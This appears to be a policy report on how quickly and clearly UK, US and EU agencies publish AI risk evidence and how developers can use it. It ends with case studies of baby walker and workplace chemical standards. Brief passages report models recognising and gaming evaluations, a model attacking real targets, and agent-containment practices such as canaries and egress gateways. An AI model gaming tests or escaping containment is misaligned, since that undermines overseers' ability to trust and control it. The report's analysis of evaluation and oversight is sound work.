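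One finding in UK AISI's December report still became outdated within four months. According to techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report*, the report found that frontier models struggled with realistic cyber challenges that required success at several stages. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps of UK AISI's simulated attack on a company network. The finding was probably correct in December, but a developer that relied on it in April to delay monitoring for long attacks would have made a mistake.

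Reports on single models come out much faster. UK AISI published its evaluation of Mythos Preview within two weeks of Anthropic's announcement, and the US centre tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and reported on it by 1 May. UK AISI published its own account of GPT-6 Astra 25 days after the model's release, although OpenAI had published the main figures on release day. Delays this short matter little for tracking capability, since even if capability doubled every four months, it would grow by less than a fifth in 25 days. They can matter a great deal if the finding concerns a fault that customers are already exposed to.

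Explaining a result takes longer than reporting it. According to its list of posts, UK AISI published an analysis of why Mythos 5 had attacked real targets on 23 October, 87 days after its staff noticed the attacks (AISI (2026)). Developers could restrict their agents' internet access without the explanation, but they needed it to judge whether to change how they train their models.

Delays may also begin before testing. If testers have to wait for access to a model, their report can be months late even if they publish it the day after the test. The Indian Express article *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* recounts reports from September 2026 that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until an American review was complete. In October, the minister said that UK AISI was testing the latest generation, including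 Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

### UK AISI's changing estimate of cyber progress

In November 2025 UK AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models can complete on their own was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months. In May it reported that two newer models had done much better than either trend predicted.

A developer that accepted the November estimate would have expected the length of tasks models can complete to grow by a factor of about 1.7 in the next six months. At the February rate it would have grown by a factor of 2.4, and the newest models exceeded that. Over a full year, the factors would be 2.8 and 5.9. Faster publication would not have prevented this error, because the November estimate was already too low as a forecast when UK AISI made it.

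Not knowing the rate also makes it harder to correct for an old measurement. Suppose the best model six months ago could complete a two-hour task. Today's best model can probably complete a task of about 3.4 hours if task length doubles every eight months, or about 4.8 hours if it doubles every 4.7 months. If a government publishes only the two-hour figure, each developer has to choose its own correction. If it also publishes a range for the doubling time, developers can at least work from the same range.

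The faster estimate is uncertain for two reasons. UK AISI calls its set of cyber tasks narrow, so the trend may not hold for other kinds of hacking, let alone for biology. The institute has also found that letting agents use more computing power changes both how capable they look and how fast the frontier appears to move. In a hypothetical case, if capability doubled over eight months and testers also raised the computing limit enough to double the newest model's score, they would measure a fourfold increase. The doubling time would then appear to be four months instead of eight.

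The higher limit may, however, be closer to what a determined attacker would use. In that case, the later measurement is better and the earlier models were stronger than they seemed. To find out, testers have to run old and new models again under the same limits. That is expensive, but UK AISI has released a tool that should help. It ends a test once the estimate is precise enough and uses the computing power on tasks where the result is still uncertain.

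Even a rough trend can help a developer decide how often to repeat a test. If the frontier doubles every *T* months, a developer that doesn't want it to advance by more than 50% between tests must test every *T* × log₂(1.5) months, or about 0.58 × *T*. That is every 4.7 months under UK AISI's November estimate and every 2.7 months under the February estimate. A company that had promised to test twice a year would have been testing slightly too rarely under the first estimate and less than half as often as it should under the second. If it had instead promised to follow the latest public estimate, it would have had to test more often after February without needing a new policy.

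### Which decisions a finding can support

Developers can best use a finding when they know which decision it bears on, how confident the government is in it, and what new information would change the government's mind. Published evidence varies a lot in how much of this it includes.

Bengio and colleagues consider it plausible that progress between now and 2030 will slow or plateau, continue at its current rate, or accelerate dramatically. No developer could use that range to decide whether to release a particular model, but it is more useful for planning. Bengio and colleagues describe what might cause each outcome. For example, shortages of data or energy could slow progress, and AI systems that speed up AI research could accelerate it. A company can watch for those signs and write a framework that would work in all three cases, with tests that depend on what a model can do rather than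 on a date. The summary gives no probabilities for the three outcomes, though the full report draws on scenarios from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and on forecasts. The report deliberately makes no policy recommendations, so developers have to work out for themselves how to respond.

A test score is much more specific. When UK AISI reported that Mythos Preview finished its simulated attack in 3 of 10 attempts, developers knew the model, the task and the limit on computing. The institute also pointed out that the network had no active defenders, so the result might not hold for a defended network. But the statistical uncertainty is large. The 95% confidence interval for the true success rate runs from about 7% to 65%. A company whose threshold was "succeeds in at least a quarter of attempts" couldn't tell from this result whether the model had reached it.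 If testers always published this range beside the score, fewer readers would assume that the true rate was 30%.

Some findings lead almost directly to a decision. On 26 October 2026 UK AISI reported on a safeguard for open-weight models that work with proteins, in which the developer removes dangerous material from the training data. The institute found the safeguard effective and selective but said it might not last if someone trained the model further. A developer can conclude that filtering the data is worth doing before it publishes the weights, but that it shouldn't rely on filtering alone.

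Intelligence agencies have said less about their reasons. In June 2026 the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that advanced hacking capabilities would become widely available within the year. CyberScoop's *Five Eyes alliance say advanced AI hacking models months away* notes that the agencies did not specifically cite secret sources or methods for this conclusion. The warning was timely and probably right. UK AISI's finding that open-weight models trail closed ones by four to seven months in hacking supports it. If a closed model came out in June, an open-weight model would match it between October and the following January. AISI's finding is easier to use than the warning, because other researchers can test the same models and a developer can see when the gap changes.

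Guidance can cover what a company should do about a risk without estimating how large the risk is. On 12 October UK AISI set out the technical practices it thinks AI developers need most urgently and how it will develop them with industry. Daws (2026), in *AISI outlines priorities to tackle frontier AI evaluation gaps*, describes this as guidance on gaps that appear while companies train and evaluate models. The guidance can help a company decide where to put its engineers first, and it came more than three months before the Accord's deadline for minimum standards. UK AISI presents it as its own view and the start of joint work, so developers should expect it to change. But a list of priorities doesn't define when a company's controls are good enough, which an auditor would need to know.

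The ten American practices of 16 October are more concrete. They concern agents in training or testing, and The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* describes several that an engineer could carry out the same week. Companies should let an agent connect only to a short list of approved addresses, through a gateway that they monitor. They should plant "canaries", decoys that reveal when an agent has got in somewhere it shouldn't. After an incident, they should check that the monitors and the shutdown mechanism work before restarting any agent. National Law Review reports that the agencies also ask companies to assume that agents will frequently find and exploit mistakes in the setup.

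A company can adopt these practices without knowing how likely an escape is, which is a great advantage when nobody has a good estimate. The practices are vague only about what level of risk is acceptable. A company should start or resume a run only if its senior leadership is satisfied with the level of risk, and one company's leaders may be satisfied much more easily than another's.

### The cryptography assessment

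On 30 November 2026, Anthropic announced that an unreleased version of Claude had found a new approach to some of the mathematics behind two standards for post-quantum cryptography. These encryption methods should withstand today's computers and future quantum computers, which could break many of the methods now in use. The result was theoretical, and Anthropic said it posed no practical danger.

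Two days later the NSA announced that AI companies had told the government about discoveries affecting encryption now in use. It said that these discoveries and quantum computing together posed "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information". The same day, however, the NSA, CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director jointly stated that their current assessment was that recent AI advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" to that cryptography. The task force and the Accord's signatories repeated this assessment on 3 December.

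Late on 2 December, a few hours after the NSA's warning, a group of technology companies urged everyone to adopt post-quantum encryption as soon as possible. The Straits Times' *‘Do not ignore this’* quotes Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, who wrote that he had been briefed on "something" that was "a big deal" and couldn't give all the details yet. The National's *US tech companies call for adoption of advanced encryption* (2026) reports that Reuters asked the agencies for comment and could not reconcile the two official statements.

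The statements may well be compatible. Steve Povolny of the security company Exabeam argues in ITPro's *Confused by warnings?* that they address different questions. An adversary can copy encrypted data today and wait until it can read it. So a threat can be serious without being immediate, and whether it matters to an organisation depends on how long its data must stay secret. If a hospital needs three years to replace its encryption and must keep its records confidential for another twenty, its current encryption has to hold for 23 years. A password that expires tomorrow needs protection only until then, so the government's reassurance is relevant to it but provides almost no information about the safety of the hospital's records.

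The three agencies made their assessment "in consultation with these technology companies", so they relied at least partly on the firms whose models had made the discoveries. That is reasonable because those firms understand the discoveries best, but it means the assessment isn't fully independent. The agencies named neither the companies nor the affected systems. The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* (2026) adds that the joint statement contains no timelines or technical requirements. The evidence lag can't be calculated because the agencies gave no date for the disclosures beyond calling them recent.

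Outsiders know much more about the discovery that Anthropic published. An American official says in Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances* that a different discovery prompted the NSA's warning. But because Anthropic's work was public, a group of independent cryptographers could examine it within days. In The Free Press Journal's *AI Fear*, one says that running the attack would take computing resources far beyond anything realistic. Another says that researchers might improve it but that the distance to a practical attack remains very large. A third warns organisations not to stop upgrading, because older methods such as RSA would take far fewer quantum resources to break. Unlike the government's assessment, these judgements include a reason and some idea of what would have to change.

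The NSA was clear with one audience, the people who run and supply national security systems. MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems* reports that the agency asked them to inventory their encryption, buy equipment that meets a named standard, and make sure they can quickly replace an algorithm if it fails. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* says they should isolate and monitor systems they can't repair at once. An official could follow these instructions without knowing what the AI companies had found.

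Some of this advice applies to AI developers themselves. Most developers promise to protect their models from theft, and a company that encrypts its model weights with an older method has good reason to replace that method. Philip Reiner of the Institute for Security and Technology, a non-profit, told CBS News that AI companies need to secure their models like national security assets. A model that can find new attacks on encryption is presumably a very attractive target for theft.

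The assessment does little to help a developer decide whether a model that can make such discoveries needs more safeguards, which is the decision an if-then commitment requires. Prince's remark about a briefing suggests that the companies that made the disclosures may have learned privately how serious a discovery has to be before the government would call it an immediate threat. A developer that wasn't briefed has only the public statement, and its next model might make the same discovery.

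The government could say more without helping a code-breaker. For instance, it could state that the discoveries are very unlikely to let anyone read ordinary internet traffic within two years, that it has moderate confidence in this judgment, and that it would reconsider if the computing power needed fell by a factor of a thousand. It could also set a date for the next review. US intelligence analysts already have common standards for wording such judgments, which define "very unlikely" as a probability of 5% to 20%. Some details would have to stay secret, and a figure for the computing power might reveal too much, but a statement of confidence and a review date would reveal hardly anything.

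### The evidence dilemma

Even if governments published evidence faster and more clearly, developers would still face what Bengio and colleagues call the evidence dilemma. Capabilities improve quickly, while evidence about the risks is slow to emerge and hard to assess. Policymakers who act early may entrench measures that don't work, but society may suffer serious harm while they wait for conclusive data. Bengio and colleagues are writing about governments, but a company with a voluntary commitment faces the same dilemma whenever a test result is unclear.

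Several companies faced this situation in 2025. Their tests could not rule out that new models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons, so they released the models with additional safeguards. The evidence was weak, but a company can sensibly act long before it has proof, as an invented example shows. Suppose that safeguards cost a developer and its users $2 million a month, and that a dangerous model would cause $50 million of expected harm a month without them. The safeguards are then worth having if the chance that the model is dangerous is above 4%. At 10%, waiting three months for a better test would save $6 million but cause $15 million in expected harm. At 2%, the expected harm would be $3 million, so the developer would do better to wait. A rough judgement from a government that the chance is well above or well below 4% would therefore be enough for the company to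 decide.

The choice is easier when a measure is easy to undo. A company can loosen a filter if better evidence later shows it wasn't needed, but it needs stronger evidence of safety before publishing a model's weights because it can't take them back.

Researchers disagree about how much evidence policymakers should demand before they act. Rishi Bommasani and his co-authors argued in *Science* in 2025 that AI policy should both rest on evidence and generate it, for example by encouraging tests before release and protecting independent researchers who look for flaws. Stephen Casper and his co-authors warned the same year, in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, that a high standard of evidence can become a reason to delay action. Companies hold much of the relevant information and may have an interest in not looking for more, so regulators who wait until harm is beyond dispute reward the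 companies that investigated least.

The two groups disagree less than this suggests. Casper and his co-authors also want early rules designed to produce information, and both he and Bommasani belong to the writing group of the *International AI Safety Report*. Few people would object to gathering more evidence, but it is harder to decide what to do in the meantime and who has to prove their case. Casper's warning carries more weight here, because for some of these risks the conclusive evidence would be a catastrophe that had already happened. Yet a rule that treats every unproven danger as real would also do damage. It would keep useful models from scientists and defenders, and leave people little reason to check whether the danger existed.

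Test results are also becoming less reliable because, as Bengio and colleagues report, models recognise tests and exploit loopholes in them more often than before. A developer could therefore receive a government result quickly and still not know how far to trust it.

A voluntary commitment can partly make up for late or unclear evidence by stating what the company will do without good evidence. A developer might promise to keep its safeguards until a test of its own model, run within the past three months, shows they are unnecessary, and to ask the government for any contrary evidence before removing them. Late evidence would then cause the company some inconvenience, but the public would stay protected.

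## Do public agencies have the money, access and independence to supply it?

UK AISI has enough money and staff to test the leading models regularly, and it often publishes what it finds. The US centre is much smaller, has no permanent head and has stopped publishing test results. Neither agency can make a developer hand over a model. The European Commission gained that power in August 2026, but it has no weapons laboratories or intelligence service of its own to assess what attackers can do.

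### Budgets and staff

Congress gives the US centre $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the budget of its British counterpart, AISI, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). AISI's website lists its funding as £66 million a year, or about $88 million at $1.33 to the pound. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* (July 2026) puts AISI's funding at almost six times the US centre's because it also counts a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund. The loan is spread over two years and brings the centre's money for this year to about $15 million. Both ratios are roughly right, but the loan will run out.

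The centre also receives a very small part of NIST's funding. In April 2026, members of the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) noted that Congress had given NIST $1.85 billion the year before, including $55 million for AI research and measurement, of which $10 million went to the centre. A $10 million laboratory trial like the one in the earlier example would use up the centre's appropriation for a year.

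Transformer reports that UK AISI has over 100 technical staff and more than three times as many staff overall as CAISI, its American counterpart. UK AISI also has priority access to public computing facilities worth more than £1.5 billion. CAISI has six teams, including one for cybersecurity and one for chemistry and biology. On 30 September 2026, NIST's *Careers at CAISI* listed all six as "not hiring at this time".

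A small agency can still do very good work. Transformer describes the centre's technical staff as some of the best in Washington, and its head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, used to lead alignment research on models at OpenAI. But a team of that size has to leave some work out, and slow, expensive projects such as uplift studies with human participants are presumably among the first it drops.

Two bills could increase the centre's funding. The AI Security and Innovation Act, which a House committee considered in June, would raise it to $20 million, the most that House budget rules then allowed. A draft of a broader bill, the Great American AI Act, would authorise $100 million, a little more than UK AISI has. Authorisation only permits the spending, so Congress would still have to appropriate the money separately.

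### Leadership and legal standing

Two heads have left the centre since April 2026. The first, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, lasted four days before the White House removed him. Some officials thought the administration's feud with Anthropic was the reason, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, which carries a Wall Street Journal report. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July. Arvind Raman has been acting head since then, while also serving as NIST's director.

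| | US centre | UK AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Annual funding | $10 million, plus about $5 million this year from a loan | £66 million |
| Staff | Less than a third of UK AISI's | More than 100 technical staff, plus policy and operations teams |
| Head | Nobody permanent since July 2026 | Henry de Zoete; an interim director took over in September 2025 |
| Legal standing | No power over developers, and no statute that sets out its current responsibilities | No direct regulatory powers |
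| Published test results | White House officials ordered a halt in June 2026, but two reports on Chinese models followed in July | Still publishing in October 2026 |

No statute sets out the centre's role, so the rest of the government can ignore it. In June, the administration restricted Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The centre seems to have tested the technology only days earlier, and officials reportedly briefed Fall on what it could do. Transformer concludes that the centre's evaluations had little influence on the decision.

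UK AISI can't compel anyone either, but it works with the National Cyber Security Centre and contributes to British regulation. Developers also report more of its findings. Transformer points out that OpenAI's published account of GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's account of Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI found and none from the US centre. The US centre may have found flaws that the companies didn't list, but other developers can't learn from those.

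### The halt in American publication

In early June 2026, White House officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, told the centre to stop publishing its model assessments while agencies carried out Executive Order 14409, according to people familiar with the matter cited by Hindustan Times. The newspaper connected the instruction with growing concern about national security. The centre continued to test models and brief other agencies. In May, officials had also told it to take down its announcement of the agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI.

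The halt was partial. CAISI (2026) finished an assessment of the Chinese model GLM-5.2 on 8 July and published its main findings. On 23 July, CAISI (2026) and UK AISI released their joint assessment of Kimi K3, a week after the Chinese company Moonshot AI launched the model and four days before it planned to release the weights. Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company, in 1 of 10 attempts. On average it reached step 17 of 32, while the most capable American models reached step 28.5.

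This was timely evidence for anyone who wanted to know what attackers could soon download. It was less informative about American models, because the written findings average those models' results without naming the models. The centre's May report on DeepSeek V4 Pro had given separate scores for GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. The June instruction may have been meant mainly for American models, or officials may have made exceptions for Chinese ones.

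The Associated Press reported on 8 November that the centre had stopped publishing its research. The centre still gives advice. In October, it joined the NSA and CISA in issuing practices for AI agents, but these contain no test results, so it doesn't seem to have resumed publishing results.

Members of both parties have objected. In June the Republican senator Ted Budd asked the White House to let the centre publish "to the extent possible". His office argued that open findings help other researchers, and that the centre's reports on DeepSeek had helped businesses avoid insecure Chinese models.

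On 13 August Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee that studies competition with China, sent Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick a list of questions to answer by 1 September. Khanna (2026) asked for the specific reasons why the centre's leaders were removed, the company agreements deleted from its website and its reports blocked. He also asked how the department would measure the risks of Chinese models without a permanent director at the centre, and whether the centre would keep testing those models for propaganda. The administration's AI Action Plan directs the centre to publish such tests where appropriate, but the centre reportedly left them out of its latest evaluations.

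Ten days earlier, five Democratic senators had asked the administration to explain within 30 days, in unclassified form, how it decides to limit access to advanced models. They warned that a "black-box" process could drive customers to Chinese models, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight*.

The Associated Press's November report contains no answers to these questions, and the White House didn't respond to the news agency's specific questions about the centre. The administration has also withheld key documents on its voluntary testing framework from Protect Democracy, the non-profit that sued for them, although the two sides had reached an agreement in September (The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*).

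### How voluntary access shapes the evidence

Under a voluntary agreement, the developer decides which model the agency tests, for how long and with what information. It may also ask for limits on what the agency publishes. Each of these choices affects what the evidence can show.

The length of access affects what testers are likely to find. If a model does something dangerous on average once in every 500 runs, testers who have time for 100 runs have only an 18% chance of seeing it. With 500 runs the chance is 63%, and with 1,500 it is 95%. A developer that allows three days of testing could therefore receive a more favorable report than one that allows six weeks, even if their models are equally dangerous. An agency that reports finding nothing should state how many runs it completed.

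Testers need information as much as they need time. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher who studies how to evaluate AI agents, told the Associated Press that testers used to look only at the final result, such as whether an agent had booked the right flight. An agent can book the right flight and still make a serious mistake along the way, which testers will notice only if they see every step. When an agent works inside a developer's own systems, only the developer has a record of those steps.

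The Kimi K3 assessment shows what an agency loses without full access. Because of how the model was hosted, the two agencies could run only some of their cyber tests. They had to estimate its overall cyber ability from a single benchmark of 41 tasks, which made the estimate less certain than those for other models. They tested the American models more fully and with the safeguards switched off, which they can do only if the developers agree.

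Voluntary access is very useful when a developer grants it generously. It is least reliable for the developers that most need an outside test, because a company that suspects its model is dangerous has the strongest reason to give testers a weaker version, shorten the test or refuse access.

### The European power to demand a model

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. Under Article 92, its AI Office can evaluate a model to check whether the developer is complying, if the developer's documents are not enough to tell, or to investigate systemic risks, which are large-scale dangers from the most capable models. The office can demand access to the model through its programming interface or other technical means, including source code, and can appoint independent experts to run the tests.

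A developer that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million. If an evaluation raises a serious and well-supported concern, the Commission can require the developer to reduce the risk, and it can restrict or recall the model.

It isn't clear whether the AI Office has used this power yet. The Act allows it to ask for documents and hold a structured discussion with the developer before it demands access to a model, so outsiders might not know about an early case.

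The AI Act also has a gap where UK AISI is strongest. It generally doesn't apply to research and testing before a model goes on the market, so a compulsory evaluation may come too late to affect the release. A developer can also avoid the Act by not offering the model in Europe. And the AI Office would depend on member states for intelligence about attackers, which they may not want to share.

The Commission's power to require tests could still improve voluntary access, even if it is never used. A developer gains less by refusing a British or American tester if the Commission can require a test a few months later. But the power could also reduce voluntary access, because a company that fears a fine may become more careful about what it tells any government.

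### Does White House involvement help or harm?

The centre formally reports to the director of NIST, but two former officials told Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's officials to report informally to one of its own offices. In October, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report from The Information that the administration planned to move three senior officials from the centre to the White House, where they would work under Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science policy director. Six months earlier, Lutnick had reportedly invited the two men to help manage the centre. A White House official said the move was necessary because of problems coordinating with the Commerce Department.

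Critics fear that officials could alter or mute the centre's findings to please the technology industry. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research institute, told the Associated Press that treating model safety as a national security matter gives the president's staff more discretion and secrecy, and overshadows risks to consumers, privacy and civil rights.

Others think that placing the centre closer to the president could give it more standing and perhaps more money. The restrictions on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 partly support this view. The centre had relevant test results at the time, but people elsewhere made the decision, and a director with regular access to them might have had more influence.

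The halt in publication supports the critics' case. White House officials ordered it, and one of them, Cairncross, is now due to supervise some of the centre's senior staff. So far there is no public evidence that anyone has changed a finding. A softened finding would be worse for developers than a withheld one, because it may lead a company to relax its safeguards when, without any report, it would know to rely on its own tests.

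UK AISI has also been close to the head of government. In July 2026 its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, was the prime minister's AI adviser, and de Zoete had held a similar post before he became director. The institute has continued to publish unwelcome results about the largest developers. An agency can therefore be close to political leaders and still publish such results, although this may be easier in Britain, which has fewer leading AI companies of its own to protect.

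The centre could gain influence while losing less of its independence if its staff settled each result before political officials saw it, and if the unclassified part were published on a fixed timetable. Officials could still disagree with the result or act on it, but they would find it harder to hide or rewrite. A law setting out the centre's responsibilities would also help, though Congress could still put pressure on the centre by cutting its budget, and the administration could do so by choosing its director.

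### Could dependence make an agency lenient?

An agency that relies on developers' goodwill for access may become reluctant to criticise them. Suppose it expects to run ten more tests with a developer and values publishing one critical report as much as one of those tests. If the report raises the chance that the developer ends the agreement by more than ten percentage points, the agency loses more than it gains by publishing. The more tests it expects to run, the smaller the risk it can accept. A legal right of access would remove this problem.

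The US centre's mission strengthens this worry. The centre is supposed to test American models for danger, but NIST also calls it industry's "primary point of contact" in the government and asks it to guard American technology against burdensome foreign regulation. Oduro (2025), in *Shaping AI Standards to Protect America's Most Vulnerable*, contrasts this with the earlier institute's aim of working with academics and civil society as well as companies. Both agencies also recruit from the companies they test. Leung worked at OpenAI, for example, and one of UK AISI's research directors came from Google DeepMind. These recruits know where to look for problems, but they may share their former colleagues' assumptions.

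OpenAI has lobbied for the centre to have more money and responsibility. This may be a sign that the centre is too gentle, but the company may also find the tests useful, or prefer technical staff it knows to security officials who might delay its products. Hindustan Times reports that analysts expected companies to worry about such delays under the executive order.

UK AISI's account of GPT-6 Astra was less favourable than OpenAI's own, which is evidence against the strongest version of this worry. A company also has a reason not to end an agreement after a bad report, because customers and officials would ask why. This evidence is limited, though, because outsiders would probably never know if an agency had softened a report or left it unpublished.

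### Can private evaluators fill the gap?

METR, a non-profit research organisation in California, measures how long a task AI agents can complete on their own. It says it takes no payment from developers for its evaluations, although it has accepted free model access and computing credits. Organisations like METR can hire quickly, and no minister or president can order them to stop publishing. But they depend on developers' permission at least as much as UK AISI does. In its August 2025 report on GPT-5, METR disclosed that OpenAI's legal and communications staff had required the right to review and approve the text.

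The external auditors in the White House Accord will probably depend on developers even more, because each company will presumably choose and pay its own. An auditor that wants its contract renewed has a reason to please the company. The companies could reduce this problem by paying into a common fund and letting someone else assign the auditors, but the Accord doesn't call for this.

In September 2026 Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI said it would do the same. Embedded evaluators could solve some of the problems of short, late access by watching a model during training, asking engineers about odd results and seeing versions that the company never releases. But the companies can limit evaluators' access or stop using them, as the Associated Press notes of independent evaluation firms generally. The promise would be worth more if evaluators could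 publicly disclose that a company had removed them or refused them information.

An industry self-regulatory body would write common rules, inspect its members and punish those that broke them. It could spread the cost of research across companies and compare incidents at all of them, which no single auditor can do. American stockbrokers have such a body, but the law requires most of them to join and a federal agency supervises it. An AI developer facing an expensive penalty might leave if it were free to.

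These private evaluators don't have the government's intelligence on attackers or its knowledge of secret weapons work unless an agency shares it. They also have no legal power to demand a model. The government can compare companies in a way that an evaluator embedded in one of them can't, and its money doesn't come from the companies under test. Private evaluators could therefore do much of the testing of what a model can do, perhaps faster than a government, but they could add little about who would misuse it.

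The draft Great American AI Act would combine the two. The US centre would license and oversee private organisations that audit models, and the largest developers would have to use one, though they wouldn't have to follow its recommendations. This would let a small agency do more with its budget, because reviewing an auditor's work costs less than repeating it. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology non-profit, told the Associated Press that the role of government testing is unclear while the administration encourages companies to rely on internal and outside evaluators. A licensing system would give the centre a definite role, and the centre could brief auditors with security clearance on threats they couldn't otherwise learn about. It would need enough expert staff to notice when an auditor had done a poor job.

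## Has public risk evidence supported voluntary standards in other industries?

Public evidence has helped private standards in several American industries, most clearly where the harm was common and easy to count. In the 1990s, hospital injury figures helped manufacturers agree on a baby walker design that stops at the top of stairs. Other cases went less well. Unpublished letters from companies shaped exposure limits for workplace chemicals, and the Environmental Protection Agency took so long over its chemical assessments that government auditors criticised it for more than a decade.

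### Baby walkers and hospital injury data

The US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) uses records from a sample of hospital emergency departments to estimate how many people each kind of product injures. Private standards bodies such as ASTM International use these estimates to decide which hazards a product standard should address. Manufacturers, consumer groups and government staff sit on ASTM's committees. ASTM's standards are voluntary unless a law adopts them.

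Baby walkers are wheeled seats that let children who can't yet walk move at up to four feet per second, according to Nationwide Children's Hospital's *Injuries Associated with Infant Walkers Still Sending Children to the Emergency Department* (2018). In 1992, about 27,000 children under 15 months went to emergency departments with walker injuries, and campaigners petitioned the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) for a ban. The commission refused, but in August 1994 it voted two to one to start writing a mandatory rule. In CPSC's *Safety Commission Votes To Begin Rulemaking On Baby Walkers*, its chairman, Ann Brown, said the commission could stop if the industry wrote an adequate standard on stair falls. Meanwhile, commission staff worked on that standard with ASTM, a standards body.

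The staff had also studied how the accidents happened, analysing 398 cases from August 1993 to August 1994 and visiting the scene in 148 of them. CPSC's *Safer Baby Walkers* reports that 83% of the incidents were falls down stairs. About half of the carers had been in the same room or area as the child, and in 51% of the stair falls there had been a closed door, a gate or some other barrier. Because more warnings to parents were unlikely to solve the problem, the walker itself had to change.

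CPSC also estimated how much a redesign was worth. Most of the injuries were stair falls, and they cost society over $250 million a year, or more than $60 for each of the four million walkers in use. A walker cost $30 to $35 at the time. The staff concluded that one that didn't fall down stairs would be worth an extra $25 to $30, and the new walkers went on sale at $40 to $55.

ASTM published the new standard in early 1997, about two and a half years after the vote. Testers launch a walker with a dummy in it across a table towards a 36-inch opening, which represents a doorway at the top of a staircase. They do this with the walker facing forwards, backwards and sideways. If it stops with part of its frame over the edge, they press down with 17 pounds of force to imitate a child leaning out. A walker that falls off the table at any point fails.

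| Period | Injuries treated in emergency departments | What had changed |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 27,000 | Campaigners had petitioned for a ban |
| 1997 | 14,300 | ASTM published the stair-fall standard early in the year |
| 2000 | 7,400 | Nearly all new walkers met the standard |
| 2003 | 3,201 | CPSC had dropped its plan for a mandatory rule |
| 2006–2009, yearly average | 2,801 | Last years before the mandatory rule |
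| Four years after the 2010 rule, yearly average | 2,165 | The law required all new walkers to pass the test |

The figures up to 2000 come from CPSC and the later ones from a study in *Pediatrics*, as The Hospitalist reports them. They are estimates from a sample, and they vary between sources. For example, CPSC's *Voluntary Standard(s)* (2008) gives a 1992 total of 25,700.

The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) ended its rulemaking on baby walkers in May 2002. The law barred it from banning a children's product as mechanically hazardous if an industry standard adequately addressed the risk and manufacturers substantially complied. CPSC's *Baby Walkers; Termination of Rulemaking* (2002) estimates that more than 99% of the walkers sold between 1997 and 2001 met the standard. High compliance was easier to achieve than in most industries because five large manufacturers dominated the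 market.

### How much of the fall did the standard cause?

The number of injuries had almost halved by 1997, when most walkers in homes must still have been the old kind, so something besides the improved standard was clearly reducing injuries. *Infant Walker–Related Injuries in the United States* (Sims, Chounthirath and colleagues, *Pediatrics*, 2018) found that injuries fell by 84.5% between 1990 and 2003. According to The Hospitalist, the study credited the improved standard, the publicity that followed the 1992 petition, and the spread of stationary activity centres, which entertain a child in one place.

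Families were also buying fewer walkers. CPSC's *Safety Standard for Infant Walkers* (2010) estimates that the number in use fell by 55% between 1996 and 2005. That alone would have cut injuries from 14,300 in 1997 to about 6,400. CPSC's estimate for 2005 was 2,600, so injuries per walker also seem to have fallen, by about 60%.

Comparing types of injury is a better test. If fewer families use walkers, burns and tip-overs should decline as fast as stair falls, whereas a standard about stairs should mainly reduce stair falls. Sims and colleagues found that stair falls dropped by 91% from 1990 to 2003. If stair falls made up about 80% of injuries at the start, all other walker injuries fell by slightly less than 60%. This suggests that the redesign caused much of the decline, although some parents with stairs may have stopped using walkers or bought better gates.

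The mandatory rule had a smaller effect. In 2008 Congress ordered CPSC to make voluntary standards for infant products mandatory and to strengthen them where that would further reduce injuries. The 2010 rule kept ASTM's stair test but made it more exact. ASTM had assumed that a walker weighed 8 pounds, but the five recent models CPSC staff checked weighed 11 to 14 pounds. ASTM's standard also did not specify most of the test equipment, so two laboratories could get different results for the same walker.

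Average yearly injuries fell by about 640 (23%) after the rule, compared with a fall of more than 17,000 between 1990 and 2003, but by 2010 there were far fewer injuries left to prevent. Sims and colleagues think part of the decline after the rule was due to lower use and the disappearance of old walkers. The rule also applied to companies that had ignored the voluntary standard. CPSC staff believed that two foreign manufacturers and one American importer were still selling walkers that didn't meet that standard.

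Now, when ASTM revises its walker standard and notifies CPSC, the new version normally becomes legally binding on all companies 180 days later. This lets private experts keep the rule up to date.

### Workplace chemical limits

The National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), a federal research agency, studies how chemicals harm workers and recommends exposure limits. A private association, the American Conference of Governmental Industrial Hygienists (ACGIH), uses such research and other evidence to publish its own limits, called threshold limit values. Its committee believes that nearly all workers can be exposed repeatedly at these levels without harm. Employers can adopt ACGIH's limits voluntarily, but only the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) can make a limit legally binding.

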